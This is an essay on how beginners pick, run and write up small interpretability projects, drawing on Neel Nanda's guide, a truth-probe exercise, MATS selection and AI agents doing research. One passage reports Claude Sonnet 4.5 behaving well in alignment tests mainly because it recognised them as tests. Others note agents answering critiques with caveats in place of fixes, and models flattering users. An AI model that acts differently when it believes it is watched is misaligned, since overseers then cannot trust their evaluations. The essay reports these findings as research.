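The vectors look almost identical even though their specific parts have nothing in common. The same model gives a similarity of 3/√10, or about 0.95, between a token's vector and the offset, which matches the roughly 95% Nanda reported between typical tokens and the mean vector. If the offset is *r* times as long as the specific parts, the average similarity between two tokens' vectors is *r*² / (*r*² + 1), so GPT-2 Small's 0.3 corresponds to an offset only about two-thirds as long as those parts.

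Subtracting the mean vector makes GPT-Neo's similarities look normal. Nanda wasn't sure what explained the offset, but he guessed that it helps control the scale of the activations when the model normalises them. He concluded that researchers should check whether zero is meaningful in their data before using a measure that depends on it.

The same problem affects causal tests. Setting a direction to zero removes any constant offset along it as well as the information, and the model may fail because the offset is missing. Setting the direction to its average value avoids this. The substitution that Gurnee and colleagues used for line lengths also avoids it, because replacing one average with another leaves any shared offset in place.

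## Nanda's advice on choosing, running and writing up a small project

The GPT-Neo puzzle came with its question already chosen. People who work alone have to find a question, decide when to give up on it and judge their own results. Nanda covers those decisions in a long guide for newcomers, which he updated in September 2025. He divides the learning into three stages:

1. Spend at most a month on the basics. This includes coding a small transformer from scratch and learning to use probes, activation patching and a few other techniques on a model such as GPT-2 Small.
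2. Spend two to four weeks on mini-projects, which are throwaway practice projects of one to five days each.
3. Move on to sprints of one or two weeks. After each one, switch to another project unless this one is going very well.

The order depends on how soon a learner gets feedback. Code runs or fails within minutes, but it can take weeks to find out whether dropping a project was right, and months to find out whether an idea was good. Someone working full-time could fit between two and twenty mini-projects into the second stage. That gives them a lot of practice at running and interpreting experiments, but too little time to learn which ideas are good, so Nanda tells beginners to "cheat" and take their ideas from elsewhere.

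### Rules for a few days' work

The usual way to borrow an idea is to repeat a published result and then extend it. Nanda warns beginners not to get stuck looking for the best project, because they won't find it. He also advises against projects that need a lot of computing power or build on very technical papers.

Exploring doesn't require a plan, as long as you keep learning something. Nanda suggests making a new plot every few minutes if the experiments are fast enough, and thinking of alternatives before starting any experiment that takes more than half an hour. He advises trying another approach after two hours without learning anything. After two or three dead ends, it is fine to pick another problem, though people who switch ideas too readily never learn to get unstuck.

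Once there is a hypothesis, Nanda wants beginners to assume it is false until they have tried hard to disprove it. Before testing it, they should set a timer for five minutes, list the ways it could be false, and turn the list into experiments. He adds that exciting results deserve the most suspicion, which follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose, for illustration, that an experiment gives a positive result for 80% of true hypotheses and 20% of false ones. If *p* is the probability that the hypothesis was true beforehand, the probability after a positive result is

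0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)).

One positive result would raise the probability of a dull hypothesis from 50% to 80%, but that of a surprising one from 5% to only 17%. The surprising hypothesis would need three independent positive results to reach 77%.

Each mini-project ends with a post-mortem of at least an hour, in which the beginner reviews what worked, what went wrong and what to do differently next time.

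### A weekend on truth probes

One of Nanda's starter problems is to take the probes from *Geometry of Truth*, which distinguish true statements from false ones, train them on a newer model and look for cases where they fail. This is a suitable weekend project because it needs only a list of sentences, a small open model and a standard classifier. The tests and timetable below apply Nanda's rules but are not his own.

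A simple training set might contain sentences like "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". A probe trained on these could be detecting a confound, namely whether the city and the country belong together. Adding "not" separates the two:

| Sentence | City and country match | True |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | Yes | No |
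| Paris is not in Japan | No | Yes |

Suppose the probe was trained only on sentences without "not". It should score close to 100% on negated sentences if it detects truth, and close to 0% if it detects the match. A score near 50% would mean that what it learned doesn't carry over to negated sentences.

If the probe fails, the next step is to train it on all four kinds of sentence. A linear probe that could only add a signal for the match to a signal for "not" would get at most three of the four kinds right, or 75%. Early linear probes on Othello-GPT failed for the same reason. A score well above 75% on unseen cities would mean the activations contain something closer to truth.

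For a causal test, let *d* be the average activation on true sentences minus the average on false ones. You can add *d* to the activations while the model reads a false sentence, then ask the model whether the sentence is true. If the model uses this direction, the logit for "true" should rise relative to the logit for "false", and by more than it does when you add random vectors of the same length.

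Nanda's example of why the comparison with random vectors matters is RMU, a method for removing knowledge from a model. Its inventors believed that it relied on a meaningful vector, but later researchers found that a random vector worked just as well, because the vector was so large that it broke the model.

| Hours | Work | When to change course |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look for earlier replications, choose a model and ask it about 50 of the sentences | The model doesn't know the facts |
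| 2–3 | Train probes at several layers on sentences without "not", and read the mistakes | Two hours pass without learning anything |
| 4 | List ways the result could be false, and write down predictions for the negated sentences | The list includes a problem that these sentences can't test |
| 5–6 | Test the negated sentences, then train on all four kinds if necessary | Accuracy stays at 75% or below |
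| 7–9 | Run the causal test | Random vectors work just as well |
| 10–12 | Write up the claim, the evidence, some randomly chosen examples and the limitations | |

These 12 hours do not include the summary or the post-mortem. If the probe fails at hour six, the project still has a result to write up. Nanda thinks a well-analysed negative result is much better than a poorly supported positive one.

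### The same format as an entrance test

Nanda also asks people who want him as a supervisor to spend about 12 hours on a project. For the 2025 round, described in *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, applicants had to work on an interpretability problem of their choice for at most 20 hours, then send a write-up and a summary. They could spend up to two more hours on the summary, and general learning beforehand didn't count toward the limit.

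He most wants an application to teach him something new. The applicant should identify a hypothesis, gather evidence for and against it, and explain both clearly. MATS's *AI Interpretability*, a page from an earlier round, adds that he considers a small, rigorous claim much better than a fascinating one made with too much confidence, and that applicants can show scepticism by discussing the limits of their evidence and other possible explanations. He also accepted work in which the applicant tried many things and interpreted the results afterwards, though he points out in his guide that such results are weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

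In the 2025 round, about 32 applicants were to join a paid five-week online phase ending in a two-week sprint in pairs. About eight of them would go on to 12 weeks in Berkeley, where each pair would write a paper and meet Nanda for an hour and a half a week. He did not say how many people applied, and he called the selection "super noisy".

In the previous cohort, five people who didn't make the final phase found other mentors through the sprint, and Nanda helped eight to ten others write papers based on their sprints. Arthur Conmy, a former scholar who now works with Nanda at DeepMind, also interviews people from the sprint whom Nanda doesn't take on, according to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*.

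Summer 2026 is the latest round of Nanda's stream with known dates. Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, gave an application deadline of 23 December 2025 and the same approximate numbers, 32 and then eight. The online phase ran from 2 February to 6 March, and the in-person phase from 1 June to 21 August.

MATS opens general applications for its Summer 2027 cohort on 17 December 2026. Nanda's stream opened before the others in the 2026 round, so applicants may need to check his dates separately. The general application process also differs from his. For Winter 2027, MATS asked for short answers and two references, then gave applicants for empirical research one or two standardised tests before they applied to particular mentors.

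### Beginners, write-ups and weak results

Beginners lack the experience that let Nanda and Gurnee finish in an afternoon. Nanda warns that novices often become confident in a research direction well before they learn to recognise a bad one. He recommends keeping the stakes low, since being wrong about a three-day mini-project that nobody depends on is useful practice.

There is some evidence that people can learn quickly this way. Five of the eight scholars in the cohort before the 2025 application round had little interpretability experience, and Nanda reported that they were doing very well. But he had selected them, and they had a supervisor. He says he mainly contributes his judgement about which problems to choose and when to stop, which takes years to acquire but little time to use. According to MATS, he has worked with about 60 scholars, so most beginners will need to find this help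 elsewhere. He suggests writing to the first authors of papers rather than to famous researchers, and asking to talk about their work before asking for supervision.

Nanda's advice on writing up depends on the stage. For mini-projects he treats a write-up as a bonus, because he wants beginners to concentrate on experiments. In the 2023 post and the MATS task, the write-up is the main output. These positions are compatible if mini-project write-ups can be private and short. Nanda observes that people often understand a project, or notice a missing experiment, only when they write about it. In 2023, for example, he found while writing that he had no overall accuracy figure. Beginners would catch such gaps by writing a page of notes after each mini-project, and those who plan to apply to MATS also need practice at full write-ups.

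Nanda encourages people to publish their results once they reach the sprint stage, because public work is the best credential a newcomer can have. Publishing quickly also gets them feedback sooner.

The main argument against quick posts is that weak results spread. The word-position project shows both this risk and the benefit of posting early. Two students took it up within a year, which might not have happened if Nanda had waited for a finished paper. But they also kept its main weakness, the link between word index and absolute position. A quick post does less damage if its headline is no stronger than its weakest test supports. By that standard, Nanda's title should have referred to what a probe can read.

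### Which questions are still worth a weekend

For serious projects, Nanda no longer recommends the kind of question he asked in 2023. His guide lists past fads, including studies that trace a behaviour to particular attention heads, as Wang and colleagues did for the task of identifying the indirect object in a sentence. He still thinks the techniques are worth learning, but he complains that researchers rarely learned anything deeper from the relevant parts of a model once they had found them. His 2022 list of 200 open problems, once an obvious place to look for a first project, has carried a notice since 2024 that it is out of date.

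In December 2025, Smith, Nanda and their co-authors explained why the DeepMind team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models. They were disappointed with the progress, and most existing techniques worked poorly on the long reasoning and complex tasks of current models. They now recommend choosing a proxy task, a measurable task that stands in for an important goal. One example is finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's reasoning.

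Their main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to misbehave in 0% of the company's alignment tests, but only because it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with that recognition from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders, a much more elaborate method, did no better.

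In the comments on the post by Smith and colleagues, one reader objected that this kind of planning steers people away from the curiosity that leads to major discoveries. The reader argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that most progress by far is incremental, and a third said that curiosity had also driven the AI progress that safety researchers now worry about. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also defends the older bet, which it describes as the hope that real understanding will pay off in ways nobody can specify in advance.

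This dispute is mostly about how a field should spend years of work, and it matters much less for a weekend practice project. Nanda tells beginners not to worry about novelty or fads in their mini-projects, and several of his own exercises still use GPT-2 Small. The choice of project matters more for a MATS application, because he holds basic science to a higher bar and prefers work on the behaviour of current models or on practical uses.

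Even so, a beginner can bring a curiosity-driven question closer to the new approach. Smith, Nanda and their co-authors suggest exploring for a fixed period (they used two weeks) and then testing the insight on a task. They accept any prediction that an experiment could prove wrong as a test, as long as understanding the phenomenon serves the larger goal. For word positions, a beginner could predict how editing the word index changes the model's output.

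### When an agent writes the code

With AI agents, the first steps of a small project take much less work. The researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, quoted in Willison (2026), used to explore an idea by putting something together clumsily or asking a student to run a quick trial. Now Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, produces a first answer with almost no human effort and a few days of GPU time. Every researcher and engineer at the interpretability company Goodfire uses AI tools daily, according to its *You and Your Research Agent*.

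In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how far agents get by themselves. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two unpublished papers, one of them about the personas that language models adopt. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and GPU time. One of each original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper as if for a leading conference.

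The agents handled the engineering. They repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although most of the colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The problems were ones that Nanda's rules are meant to prevent:

- The agents abandoned reasonable hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.
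- One agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".
- Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, though their papers did not meet their own standard.
- AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, without rethinking the data or the method.

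The last of these is a warning for anyone who copies the 2023 post. A limitation that takes a minute to state may take an afternoon to remove, and a long list of caveats can look like rigour. MATS applicants could also get into the habit of listing limitations instead of removing them, since they know that Nanda rewards stated limitations.

The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. The original researchers had spent months on their questions, so the result doesn't show that an agent would fail at a weekend replication. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but newer models have come out since.

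Nanda strongly recommends using language models, including for the MATS task, because he wants to see how applicants would really work. They remain responsible for the quality, and he rejects write-ups that read like "LLM slop". His other rules depend on the purpose:

- When working through a tutorial, use the model only as a tutor and write the code yourself.
- In a project, let it write much of the code, but reimplement the key experiments by hand before publishing if it wrote most of them.
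- When asking for criticism, pretend that someone else wrote the work, because models tend to flatter the user.

Nanda expected his advice on language models to become outdated quickly, and newer models have overtaken the ones he named in 2025. Coding agents also weaken one reason for the order of his three stages, since they can now do much of the coding and debugging that he wanted beginners to learn first. Judging whether an experiment tests the right thing still takes practice, and faster coding leaves more time for it. If an agent writes the truth probe's code in an hour, a beginner can spend the rest of the morning on the negated sentences and the random vectors.
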